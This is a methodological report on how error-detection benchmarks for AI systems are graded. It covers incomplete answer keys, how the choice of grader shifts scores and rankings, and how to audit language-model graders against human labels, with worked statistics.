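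Paina and colleagues checked the unmatched findings in PROBE, their October 2026 benchmark of bugs that maintainers later fixed. Measured against the key, precision was below 9% for every detector in the main comparison. The researchers then gave 100 findings from each of nine detectors to a panel of models with access to the code. Two models judged each finding and had to write a demonstration that triggered the bug with realistic input. If they disagreed, two other models judged it, and if those also disagreed, the result was inconclusive. Among findings with a conclusive result, the panel confirmed as real bugs 84% of those that didn't match the key and 96% of those that did.

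The panel also found differences between models that had similar precision against the key. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 6.7% and 6.4%, but the panel confirmed 95% of Sol's findings and only 73% of Gemini's.

To check the panel, one of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which model had produced each finding. The researcher was unsure about 43. On the 131 findings where both gave a definite verdict, they agreed 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. In all nine disagreements, the panel had confirmed a finding that the researcher rejected, so the panel was more lenient. Of the findings each decided among the 180, the panel confirmed 86% and the researcher confirmed 75%. The share of real bugs may therefore be lower than the panel's figures, but most of the findings still appear to be real.

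### How high precision could be

PROBE's estimated precision ceiling of 26–47% is based on how quickly maintainers fix old bugs. The key's 2,457 bugs cover only 18 months of fixes. Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the timing of these fixes. The curves predict 5,200 to 5,900 fixes within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. A perfect detector that reported exactly those bugs would include many that aren't yet in the key, so its precision would be between 26% (2,457 ÷ 9,400) and 47% (2,457 ÷ 5,200).

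The ceiling depends on the choice of five to ten years. The same curves give anything from 13,000 to 748,000 for the total number of bugs that maintainers would ever fix. But the best precision in the main comparison, 8.1%, is less than a third of even the 26% ceiling, so the missing future fixes can't explain all of the shortfall.

Paina and colleagues conclude that the detectors find real bugs, but mostly not the ones that maintainers fix. They estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Whether reporting such a bug should count as correct depends on the purpose of the test. A maintainer with little time may care whether a bug is worth fixing, but for a test of error detection it only matters whether the bug is real.

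### Adding missing errors to the key

Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review unmatched findings, add the real ones to the key and grade every detector again. They suggest concentrating on new kinds of finding, so that experts don't have to check everything after each experiment. The same review can improve entries in the key that repeatedly match several findings, since these are probably too vague.

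Test authors can also expand the key before the test. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 391 problems that human reviewers had pointed out in proposed code changes. They used six models to produce more comments, and 80 software engineers checked 2,145 of them. At least two judged each comment, and a smaller team settled disagreements. The final key has 1,505 entries. A detector that found only the original 391 would have 100% recall against the old key and 26% against the new one.

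Pooling findings in this way can favour the models that contributed to the pool. Zhang and colleagues later tested five of their six contributing models. A model that repeats a real error it contributed gets credit, whereas a new detector that finds a different real error may get none. Phan and colleagues face the same problem in *PRISM*, where the key combines flaws that human and model reviewers reported and a language model accepted as valid. They measure recall as a share of these pooled flaws, since nobody knows how many flaws a paper really has. One safeguard is to score each contributing detector again without the entries that only it supplied.

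### Wrong entries in the key

A key can also contain entries that aren't errors. Paina and colleagues had a model review all 2,457 entries with access to each repository's history. It rejected 209 (8.5%), some because the bug had entered the code after the snapshot. The researchers also checked 100 entries by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and rejected 12.

The model rejected 17 of the same 100 entries, but the two reviews had only six rejections in common. They agreed on 83 entries, mostly because both accepted the large majority. The kappa was only 0.29, which Paina and colleagues describe as barely better than chance. Paina and colleagues kept the whole key because removing the 209 entries the model rejected would probably have lost many good entries and left many bad ones.

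Wrong entries in an answer key lower the highest recall a detector can reach. If 12% of the entries were wrong, a detector that found every real error and made no false claims would score 88%. The best recall in the main PROBE comparison, 20.8%, would then correspond to 23.6% of the real bugs, provided that no finding matched a wrong entry. The 12% is only a rough guide to PROBE as a whole. The model rejected entries in the sample at twice its overall rate, so the sample may contain unusually many doubtful entries.

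The ranking of detectors is more reliable than their scores, because entries in the answer key that no detector matches lower every detector's recall by the same proportion. The ranking can still be wrong if a detector makes the same mistake as the key and earns credit for it. This seems most likely when a model writes the entries. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which used models to plant errors, examined 40 of them and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

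### Whether to report precision

Test authors can report precision against the key, report it after checking the unmatched findings, or leave it out.

| Choice | Reasons for it | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| Against the key | It is cheap, and anyone with the verdicts can recalculate it | It counts real errors outside the key as wrong |
| After separate checking | It comes closest to the share of findings that are true | It is expensive, and the checkers make mistakes too |
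| Not at all | It avoids publishing a misleading figure | It hides wrong findings and favours detectors that write long reports |

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of automated code review, does not report precision because its answer key covers only the defects that one reference solution reveals, and some comments can't be judged right or wrong without knowing what the programmers intended. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also reports only recall on its planted errors, because experts would be needed to tell errors that were already there from false alarms.

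The same paper shows why precision still matters to users. Its researchers put one of the review tools online and examined 283 comments that users had voted down. A model sorted the comments by the likely reason for the downvote, and the largest group, 38.5%, was false alarms. Few users voted, so this figure doesn't estimate the tool's precision, but false alarms are a problem that recall doesn't measure.

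As a compromise, Xu and colleagues report recall together with the share of findings that match a known flaw. They consider precision unmeasurable because every video in their test has at least one flaw, which leaves no flawless videos on which to count false alarms. Their system found more flaws than the question-by-question baseline, but it also gave people 871 findings to read, of which 26% matched a known flaw. The baseline gave them 557, of which 29% matched.

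Checking a random sample of unmatched findings is often affordable. In the invented test from the start of this report, 60 of the 300 findings match the key, which gives a precision of 20%. Suppose experts check 40 of the 240 unmatched findings and confirm 10. If the same share of all 240 is real, that adds 60 real findings and raises the estimated precision to 40%. Paina and colleagues paid $0.86 per finding for their panel of models, over 100 times the cost of matching a finding against the key, but checking all 900 findings cost $772. The sample should include findings from every detector, because the share of unmatched findings that are real can differ between detectors as much as it did between Sol and Gemini.

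## How much the choice of grader changes the reported accuracy

Researchers can measure how much the choice of grader affects the score by saving the detectors' reports and grading the same reports with both graders. If the detectors wrote new reports for the second grader, the score could change even if both graders were equally strict.

A second grader can shift every score, change the gaps between detectors, or change their order. Suppose a lenient grader gives detector A a hit rate of 60% and detector B 50%. Three stricter graders might score the same reports like this:

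| Grader | Detector A | Detector B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 50% | |
| Strict, version 1 | 40% | 30% | Both scores fall, and A still leads by 10 points |
| Strict, version 2 | 40% | 20% | A's lead doubles |
| Strict, version 3 | 30% | 35% | B overtakes A |

Detector A scores best under every grader except the last, but each strict grader gives a different count of missed errors than the lenient one does.

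### Two model graders and 245 withdrawn papers

All these effects appear in the results of Zhang and Abernethy, who gave 245 withdrawn papers to five detectors from 2025. Each detector could report up to five problems per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then separately compared every finding with the authors' withdrawal note. The table shows the share of papers with at least one credited finding when the detectors read them as PDFs.

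| Detector | Average findings per paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader | o3 as grader | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 80.4% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 72.7% | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 68.2% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 66.5% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 24.1% | 12.2% | 11.0% |

With Gemini as the only grader, o3 seems to find four in five of the errors that led authors to withdraw their papers, but it finds fewer than half when both graders must agree. The difference comes from 79 papers on which Gemini gave o3 credit and the other grader did not.

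Zhang and Abernethy couldn't recruit experts to check those 79 papers, so there are no human labels to show which grader was right. Gemini's guess about equation 13 suggests that it was sometimes too lenient, but one case can't show how often. The o3 grader may have rejected some good matches, which the joint rule would then reject too. Where a withdrawal note was vague, both graders could also have accepted the same wrong findings, so the true hit rate could lie outside the range of 48% to 80%.

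The gaps between detectors change too. Moving from the Gemini grader to the joint rule increases o3's lead over o4-mini from 7.7 to 10.2 points but cuts its lead over Claude from 56.3 to 37.2 points. The ratio of o3's hit rate to Claude's still rises, from 3.3 to 4.4.

The detectors that reported the most findings gained the most from the lenient grader. Grading with Gemini instead of o3 added 30 points to o3's score as a detector and 32 to o4-mini's, but only 12 to Claude's. When the detectors read the papers' LaTeX source files instead of PDFs, Claude reported 3.4 findings per paper instead of 1.6, and its gain from the Gemini grader rose to 22 points. False acceptances would produce this pattern, because a longer report contains more findings that could be wrongly accepted. But false rejections by o3 could also produce it, if the detectors that reported more findings also found more of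 the real errors.

With PDFs, the choice of grader changes the order in the middle of the table, where o4-mini is second under the Gemini grader and fourth under the joint rule. Under the joint rule, the detectors in second, third and fourth place scored hits on 96, 94 and 93 papers, so a few different papers in the sample could have reversed their order. With LaTeX files, the order is the same under all three gradings, with o4-mini second. The results therefore support o3's first place and Claude's last place, but not a ranking of the three detectors between them.

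The same two graders disagreed more about precision. Zhang and Abernethy gave them the PDFs and asked whether each finding was a real problem, regardless of the withdrawal note. With Gemini as the grader, average precision was 70.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.1% for Claude. With o3, it was 39.7% and 47.5%. Switching from Gemini to o3 therefore moves Claude from third place to first. The Gemini grader was a later version of the Gemini detector, so it may have been biased towards similar findings, but nobody can tell without human labels. Claude's averages cover only the 35% of papers in which it reported any problem.

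### A difference that one grader removes

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared two versions of the same detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detector looked for errors in answers that other AI systems had written from retrieved passages. It saw those passages in the *informed* version but not in the *blind* version.

In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system answered that the passages didn't give the cost, although one of them gave a price per square foot. The blind detector found nothing wrong in three attempts, but the informed one caught the contradiction.

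Kumar and colleagues measured the difference using 400 answers in which human annotators had marked 562 errors. They graded the detectors' reports both with a small language model, which judged whether a complaint identified the marked error, and with a text rule, which checked whether the detector's quotations overlapped with the marked error.

| Grader | Recall of the blind detector | Recall of the informed detector |
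|---|---|---|
| Language model | 65% | 91% |
| Quotation overlap | 95% | 92% |

Seeing the passages raises the detector's recall by 26 points when a language model grades the reports. When the reports are graded by quotation overlap, the detector that doesn't see the passages scores about three points higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

This happened because the blind detector quoted so much text. On a smaller sample, Kumar and colleagues found that three models flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers when they couldn't see the passages, and 25–57% when they could. A detector that quotes three-quarters of an answer will overlap with most of the errors in it, whatever it complains about. If the blind detector had quoted the sentence about the cost of a second floor and complained about its tone, it would have earned credit under the text rule.

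The two graders agreed on 94% of the marked errors for the informed detector but only 70% for the blind one. The blind detector's recall also differed by 30 points between the graders, so nearly all the disagreements must be errors that the text rule credited and the language model didn't.

Other evidence suggests that the passages do help. The dataset's own scoring rule compares the characters a detector flags with those the annotators marked. It combines recall and precision in an F1 score, so quoting too much text lowers the score. Under this rule, the three models scored 0.19–0.22 without the passages and 0.34–0.48 with them. Kumar and colleagues also tested the models on 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, which requires no matching. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, is 0.5 by chance.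 It rose from 0.57–0.59 without the document to 0.78–0.80 with it.

These results don't show how much of the 26-point gain in recall is real. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, did not have a person check the matches. In one of their two automatic checks, they paired each report with a marked error from a different answer, and the language model accepted only 3 of 300 pairs as matches. The model therefore doesn't accept everything, but an error from another answer is easier to reject than a complaint that cites the right sentence for the wrong reason.

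In the other check, a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, redid the matching on a sample. It credited the blind detector with finding 65% of the errors, compared with 67% under the original grader. Both graders credited the informed detector with 91%. On a different dataset, of news summaries, Claude was much stricter. It lowered the blind detector's score from 96% to 75% and the informed detector's from 91% to 72%. This is the clearest example of a simple shift, because both scores fell by about 20 points and the gap between them hardly changed.

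### Strict and loose rules for error reports

Error-detection tests rarely publish both a strict keyword score and a logical-equivalence score for the same reports. The closest comparison is a pilot that Xi and colleagues ran to choose the grader for FLAWS. Five detectors looked for planted errors in 19 papers, each in two versions with different errors, which gave 190 cases. The researchers graded each case by edit distance, with a language model and by hand. The rates they published imply these counts:

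| Grader | Cases credited | Of these, also credited by people | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance and language model must agree | 33 | 21 | 17% |
| Language model | 41 | 26 | 22% |
| People | 42 | 42 | 22% |
| Edit distance | 48 | 33 | 25% |
| Either edit distance or language model | 56 | 38 | 29% |

The language model gave almost the same hit rate as people did, but often for different cases. It credited 15 cases that people had rejected and rejected 16 that people had credited. These mistakes nearly cancelled out in the total, but they might not for another set of detectors. Edit distance agreed with people on more cases than the language model did, even though its total was further from theirs.

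The language model was instructed only to judge whether two excerpts came from the same place in the paper. The pilot therefore compares two ways of matching locations, and neither checks the detector's explanation.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue in computer security, gives each type of flaw a name and a number, which makes it easy to grade the same output by both a strict and a loose rule. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) applies both kinds of rule to one small model's output on 200 short Java programs, half with a security flaw. The model read each program as source code, as a syntax tree (a detailed breakdown of the code's grammar) and as a behaviour tree (a shorter outline of the program's steps and conditions).

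| Input format | Recall if the name or number is right | Recall if the number is right |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 75% | 54% |
| Syntax tree | 72% | 59% |
| Behaviour tree | 83% | 68% |

The behaviour tree has the highest recall under both rules. Source code leads the syntax tree by three of the 100 flawed programs under the looser rule but trails it by five under the stricter one, so neither difference is large.

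Most of the drop in accuracy with syntax trees under the stricter rule comes from ten programs that allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run harmful code in other people's browsers. When the model read these programs as syntax trees, it earned credit for all ten under the looser rule and for none under the stricter one. The correct category was CWE-80, and Basic and Giaretta point out that the strict rule rejects CWE-79, the broader category that contains it, even though that answer is partly right. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trains models to find security flaws, avoids this problem by accepting the direct parent or child of the correct category. For its main results, it uses a language model to check whether the detector identified the flaw's root cause.

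The choice of grader can also decide a comparison between two skills. *FinReasoning* (2026) tests models on errors in financial writing and concludes that they are better at explaining errors than at correcting them. It scores both tasks with a language model and with two measures based on embeddings, BERTScore and SimCSE. The scores for errors in terminology were:

| Task | BERTScore | SimCSE | Language model |
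|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the error | 66.0 | 67.5 | 49.9 |
| Correcting the text | 36.7 | 35.7 | 50.4 |

Explaining leads by about 30 points on the embedding measures but trails by half a point on the language model's scores. *FinReasoning* averages the three measures and reports a gap of 20.2 points. It also cites the high correlations between the embedding measures and the language model (0.86 and 0.91) as evidence that the scoring is reliable. But a correlation only shows whether scores tend to rise and fall together, so two graders can correlate highly even if one consistently gives explanations 16 points more.

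### When the order changes

Researchers have regraded short-answer tests for more models, so those tests offer more evidence about rankings. Short answers are easier to grade than error reports, so graders probably disagree more often on error reports.

The choice of grader hardly matters when the answer is a whole number. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a set of exam questions, fixed rules and a language model agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. But the rules could extract an answer from only 74% of the responses, so the agreement rate leaves out the responses that were hardest to read.

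The choice of grader matters more when an answer can be written in several ways. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) rescored stored answers to maths problems under three rules. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 69.0% under the strictest rule, 74.9% under the standard rule and 77.8% under the most lenient, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.0%, 81.3% and 88.0%. Gemini's lead ranged from 6.4 to 10.2 points. It gained more from the lenient rule because it more often wrote answers in an unusual format, such as a fraction with a slash.

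Rankings change more in larger comparisons. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) tested 18 models on plant images, first with keyword scoring and then with two language models as graders. The top five models kept their order, and at least half of the 18 moved by no more than two places, but one model rose seven places and two fell eight. The paper attributes the changes to keyword scoring having given a few wordy models slightly too much credit, much as quotation overlap did for the blind detector.

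*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) reports the most extreme case. It graded twelve models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, using strict text matching and then a language model. The two methods ranked the models very differently, with a rank correlation of −0.27, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. With only twelve models, this is not significantly different from zero. One DeepSeek model came last under text matching but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either grader accepted it, because the language model accepted 93.9% of the answers that text matching had rejected.

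Close scores help explain such large moves. The language-model grader gave all twelve models scores between 87% and 95%, so a few more correct answers could move a model several places. Pall also tested whether longer answers were more likely to gain from the second grader, and found that length didn't explain the differences after accounting for question type and model.

There is strong evidence that the choice of grader shifts reported accuracy, because scores moved in every regrading of free text, often by 20 points or more. Gaps between detectors usually change too. Their ranking changes less often, and mostly among detectors with similar scores. A clear lead can still disappear if one detector writes or quotes much more than the other, as the blind detector did. For error reports, the evidence about ranking comes from only a handful of detectors.

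### How to regrade stored reports

Test authors can measure how much their own results depend on the grader with the following procedure:

1. **Store the outputs.** Keep each detector's full report as well as the findings extracted from it. Parsing can affect the score as much as the grader does, as Zheng and Hsu found, and nobody can repeat it without the original text.

2. **Freeze the graders.** Record the rules, the language model's exact version, its instructions and settings, and the version of the answer key. Decide which score will be the main result before seeing either one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also fixes the interpretation in advance. If a reviewer's score for flagging anything exceeds its score for giving the right reason by more than 10 points, the paper will describe the difference as credit for wrong reasons.

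3. **Give both graders every finding.** It is tempting to regrade only the rejected ones. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) used a language model to regrade physics answers to which a text matcher had not given full marks. This was worth doing, because one model turned out to have solved 29 of 68 problems that it had apparently failed in all eight attempts. But this kind of regrading can't catch answers that wrongly received full marks the first time.

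4. **Repeat the language model's grading.** A frozen model can still give different verdicts on the same input, so the published score should come with the variation between runs. A second model is also useful. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined 15 cases in which its researchers expected one model to beat another. The expected order held in 12 cases under the main grader, but in only 8 under every grader.

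5. **Publish both scores and the overlap.** For each detector, report how many findings both graders accepted, how many only one of them accepted, and how many both rejected. The totals alone can hide most of the disagreement, as they did when the keyword rule graded the five leakage findings.

6. **Inspect the disagreements.** Someone who doesn't know which detector wrote each finding should read them and note the cause, such as a paraphrase that the text rule missed, a quotation with an irrelevant complaint, or a vague entry in the key. If the disagreements are much more common for one detector, as they were for the blind one, its score is less reliable than the others.

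A person should also read some findings on which the graders agree. In the pilot by Xi and colleagues, edit distance and the language model both credited 33 cases, but people rejected 12 of them.

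## Checking the grader against human judgement

Test authors need a human audit to measure how often a grader makes mistakes. They have people label a sample of findings, treat those labels as correct, and count how often the grader's verdict differs. Comparing two graders doesn't show how often either is wrong.

### How to run an audit

1. Draw a sample of findings that includes every detector, and record how you chose them.
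2. Remove the grader's verdict and the detector's name.
3. Ask two people who know the subject to label each finding separately, using the same match criterion as the grader.
4. Settle their disagreements, but keep the original labels.
5. Count the findings in each combination of human label and grader's verdict.
6. Freeze the grader. If the audit leads to a change, run a new audit on findings that nobody has examined.

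The annotators need the document as well as the finding and the answer key, even if the grader works without the document. Otherwise they can't check a guess like the one about equation 13.

Hiding the grader's verdict matters most for borderline findings, where an annotator who knows that the grader accepted a finding may look for reasons to agree. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tests whether AI assistants should delete stored facts that seem out of date, and uses a program to grade the assistants' short answers. To audit the program, an annotator labelled 120 answers without knowing which model wrote them, under which experimental condition, or how the program had graded them. Nobody opened the file with that information until the annotator had finished every label.

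When two annotators disagree, they can discuss the case or ask a third person to decide. Their original labels are still useful because they show how hard the task is for people. If two experts agree on only 90% of findings, a grader can't be expected to agree with each of them on 99%.

### What each kind of sample can measure

The invented test from the start of this report has 300 findings. The grader accepts 66, of which 54 are true matches, and rejects 234, of which 6 are true matches.

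A random sample of 50 findings would contain about ten true matches. The test authors can use it to estimate any property of the grader, including its sensitivity and specificity. But the estimate of sensitivity would depend only on those ten or so matches, one of which the grader would probably have rejected.

They could instead draw 50 accepted findings and 50 rejected ones, which is a sample stratified by verdict. About 41 of the accepted findings and one of the rejected ones would be true matches. It is tempting to conclude that the grader found 41 of 42 true matches, a sensitivity of 98%. That is too high, because the sample contains most of the accepted findings but only about a fifth of the rejected ones. Each group has to be scaled up to its real size:

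accepted true matches = 66 × 41/50 = 54.1  rejected true matches = 234 × 1/50 = 4.7

sensitivity = 54.1 ÷ (54.1 + 4.7) = 92%

This estimate is close to the true value of 90%, but one more true match among the 50 rejected findings would have lowered it to 85%. Test authors who care about sensitivity should therefore spend most of their effort on rejected findings.

Two graders can be compared by auditing only the findings on which they disagree, which takes less work than auditing them all. Suppose they disagree on 20 findings, and people agree with grader A on 14 and with grader B on 6. Grader A then makes eight fewer mistakes than grader B in the whole test, because on every other finding they are either both right or both wrong. The audit doesn't show how many findings both graders got wrong, so neither grader's error rate can be calculated from it.

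| Sample | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Agreement, sensitivity and specificity | It may contain few true matches |
| Stratified by verdict | The share of accepted findings that are right and of rejected findings that are wrong; sensitivity and specificity after scaling | Unscaled totals are misleading |
| Disagreements between two graders | Which grader makes fewer mistakes, and how many fewer | It misses mistakes that both graders make |
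| Rejected findings only | How often a rejection is wrong | It misses every false acceptance |

### A random sample and a check of every accepted finding

Liu and Böhme (2026) combined two of these approaches in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. Their detector, CREED, prompts a language model to identify what a programmer assumed when writing a function and how that assumption could fail. They compared it with four other methods on 50 functions with known security flaws. The five methods produced 912 findings, which GPT-5.4 graded against the public description of each flaw, the developers' message about the fix and the fix itself.

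Two PhD students in security then labelled a random sample of 50 findings without seeing the grader's verdicts. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the grader's verdicts matched theirs on 48. The other two were false rejections. Liu and Böhme also checked every finding the grader had accepted and found only one false acceptance.

An agreement rate of 96% from 50 findings is not very precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The same rate from 200 findings would give an interval of 92% to 98%.

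Sensitivity is much less certain. At least 122 of the 912 findings were correctly accepted matches, so a random sample of 50 would contain about seven. Adding the two false rejections makes roughly nine true matches, of which the grader accepted seven, giving a sensitivity of 78% with an interval from 45% to 94%. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that the grader rarely accepts a wrong finding, but it included too few true matches to estimate precisely how often the grader rejects a correct one.

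False rejections lowered the published score. The grader credited CREED with finding 39 of the 50 flaws, a recall of 78%. When Liu and Böhme examined the other 11, they found that the grader had wrongly marked two of them as misses. Counting those two would raise recall to 82%. They left the score unchanged and describe it as a lower bound. Correcting CREED's score would have been unfair to the other methods unless someone checked their misses in the same way.

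There were few enough accepted findings for a person to check them all. The drawback is that the person knows the grader's verdict on each one, because they check only accepted findings. Mixing in some rejected findings would hide the verdict.

### The FLAWS audit

Xi and colleagues audited their grader on 29 papers from FLAWS. Each paper came in two versions, each with an error planted by a different model. Three graduate-level machine-learning researchers shared the labelling, with two working separately on each paper. They judged 57 of the 58 errors valid. Five detectors looked for each valid error, which gave 285 identifications to check.

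For 32 identifications (11%), the two annotators disagreed about whether the detector had found the error. Xi and colleagues left these out and compared the grader with the annotators on the remaining 253.

| | Both annotators say "found" | Both say "missed" | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 62 | 6 | left out |
| Grader rejects | 1 | 184 | left out |
| Total | 63 | 190 | 32 |

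They report agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The scale is the same as for kappa. For the two annotators, the calculation goes as follows:

1. They disagreed on 32 of 285 identifications, so the observed disagreement is 11.2%.
2. Together they gave 570 labels. The 63 agreed finds and 32 disputes contribute 2 × 63 + 32 = 158 "found" labels, which leaves 412 "missed" labels.
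3. Two labels drawn at random from these 570 would differ with probability 2 × 158 × 412 ÷ (570 × 569), or 40.1%. This is the expected disagreement.
4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.112/0.401, or 0.72.

The published figure is 0.73 (interval 0.62 to 0.80). Xi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.93 (interval 0.89 to 0.96) for the grader and the annotators.

Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own share of "yes" verdicts, whereas alpha calculates it from everyone's labels pooled together. Alpha can also handle more than two annotators and missing labels, which helps when several people divide up the documents. Both measures give an agreement of 0.93 between the grader and the annotators.

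### Why leaving out disputed cases flatters the grader

The 0.93 and 0.73 figures cover different cases, so they are not evidence that the grader is more reliable than the annotators. The grader was scored only on identifications that people agreed on, which are probably the easy ones.

The comparison is fairer if it includes the 32 disputed cases missing from the table. In each, one annotator said "found" and the other said "missed", so the grader must agree with exactly one of them. Averaged over the two annotators, it agrees with a person on 16 of the 32. Adding these to the 246 agreements in the table gives 262 of 285, or 92%, instead of 97%. The grader's alpha against a single annotator would then be about 0.8, whatever its verdicts on the disputed cases, which is still slightly higher than the annotators' agreement with each other.

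The grader's seven known mistakes raised the measured hit rate by only two percentage points. The disputes matter more because, depending on how a third person settled them, the human-judged hit rate over all 285 could have been anywhere from 22% to 33%.

In Xi and colleagues' pilot, which kept all disputed cases, people rejected 18 of the 56 cases that the same rule credited, compared with 6 of 68 in the audit. The audit's lower rate may partly come from leaving out disputed cases, though the papers and one of the detectors also changed.

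### When a high agreement rate means little

In most error-detection tests, the great majority of findings don't match the known error, so a grader can agree with people most of the time by rejecting every finding. In the invented test, a grader that rejected all 300 findings would agree with careful readers on 240 of them, or 80%, but its sensitivity and kappa would both be zero.

The same problem arises when nearly every verdict is yes. Kumar and colleagues, who compared detectors with and without access to source passages, had a second language model repeat a sample of their grader's decisions:

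| Detector | Share of errors credited | Agreement between the two graders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passages | 65–67% | 92% | 0.83 |
| With the passages | 91% | 96% | 0.77 |

The row with the higher agreement has the lower kappa because kappa corrects for chance agreement. When both graders credit 91% of the errors, they would agree about 84% of the time by chance, which leaves only about 16 points for improvement over chance. When they credit about two-thirds, chance agreement is about 55%.

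Kappa depends on how common matches are, so a value from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected findings doesn't apply to the whole test. It also treats false acceptances and false rejections alike. The four counts in the table should always accompany it.

### When the mistakes all go one way

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, show how a grader can have an excellent kappa and still inflate every score. The benchmark tests models on tiny details in crowded pictures, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. A program tidies up the text of each answer and accepts it if it matches the key. Otherwise, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the picture to judge whether the answer means the same as the key.

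Three reviewers checked 1,800 answers from six runs of the 300-question test. They agreed with the automatic grading on 1,736 (96.4%), which gives a kappa of 0.93. Of the 64 disagreements, 61 were false acceptances and 3 were false rejections. In one false acceptance, the key was "cat" and the model had answered "a Hello Kitty doll". In a false rejection, the model had read four characters on an ornament where the key contained only the first two.

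| Run | Automatic score | Human score | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 33.3% | 28.7% | 14 | 0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.0% | 34.0% | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0% | 43.0% | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0% | 53.3% | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 55.3% | 52.3% | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, additional run | 53.0% | 53.0% | 3 | 3 |

Overall, the automatic score was 47.3% and the human score was 44.1%. A larger test would not remove this gap of about three points, because mistakes in one direction don't cancel out. The gap was widest for the weakest model. In each of the first five runs, the grader accepted 6–8% of the answers that people marked wrong, so a model that gives more wrong answers gets more undeserved credit. Correcting the grader's mistakes also reversed the order of the two Gemini 3.1 Pro runs.

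Gemini 3.1 Pro was grading its own answers in those two runs. The reviewers agreed with its grades on 97% of answers in one run and 98% in the other, at least as often as for the other models, so this audit provides no evidence that it favoured its own answers.

Test authors should check whether an uneven split between the two kinds of mistake could be chance before treating a grader as biased in one direction. If both kinds were equally likely, a split as uneven as 61 to 3 would almost never occur, but one at least as uneven as the 6 to 1 in the FLAWS audit would occur one time in eight. The FLAWS grader may well be lenient, but seven mistakes are too few to prove it.

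Once an audit has shown the size and direction of the mistakes, test authors can use the results to adjust the published score.

### A repaired grader needs a new audit

An audit often reveals mistakes that are easy to fix. If the test authors fix them and then measure agreement on the same findings, the figure will be too high, because they designed the changes around those findings. For example, if a grader made eight mistakes in a sample of 80 and they wrote a special rule for each, it would score 100% on that sample but might be no better on any other.

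The first version of Vinayaka's grader accepted any answer that contained the correct text. The next matched whole words, but still accepted an answer that began with "UNKNOWN" and then mentioned the correct value. After an audit of 80 answers exposed the remaining faults, Vinayaka wrote stricter rules. The grader now fails any answer that begins by declining to answer, and judges a yes-or-no answer by its first "yes" or "no". It also has a list of accepted alternatives for things with more than one name.

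Vinayaka then set the 80 answers aside because they "cannot validate the grader that those findings helped define". The audit of 120 answers described earlier replaced them. The annotator agreed with the new grader on 118 of the 120 answers (98.3%, with an interval from 94.1% to 99.5%), and kappa was 0.96. The grader had accepted 82 answers, two of them wrongly, and all 38 of its rejections were right.

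Both wrongly accepted answers mentioned the correct value without committing to it. Another rule might have caught them, but Vinayaka did not change the grader because that would have required a third sample. The new sample contained 40 answers from each of three models and 20 from each of six question types. Equal numbers make weaknesses easier to find, but they don't reflect how often each kind of answer occurs in the full test. Vinayaka therefore treats the error rates for individual groups only as a guide to where problems lie. Only one person annotated the audit, so it couldn't measure how often people would disagree.

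Regrading all the stored answers with the repaired rules did not overturn the main results. One effect close to zero changed sign, from −0.005 to +0.005.

Xi and colleagues kept tuning separate from validation by choosing their grader on 20 papers that are not in FLAWS, while Paina and colleagues' tuning and validation overlapped slightly.

### Checks that need no people

Human audits are slow, so test authors may want faster checks to run whenever they change a prompt or a model. One such check, the *mismatched-pair control*, gives the grader a detector's report and a known error from a different document. The report can't have found that error, so any match is a false acceptance.

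Kumar and colleagues ran this control on two datasets. Their grader accepted 3 of 300 mismatched pairs in one and 0 of 298 in the other, a set of news summaries. So the grader doesn't accept a complaint just because it sounds like the right kind.

A grader that rejected everything would pass this control, so the control cannot detect false rejections. Its non-matches are also very easy to reject. A harder version would pair each finding with a different known error from the same document, ideally one involving the same passage or technical term. Someone would first have to check that the two errors are different.

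To check for false rejections, test authors can reword entries from the answer key and see whether the grader matches each one to the original. This check is easier than real grading, because a reworded entry contains all the detail of the original and a detector's finding may not.

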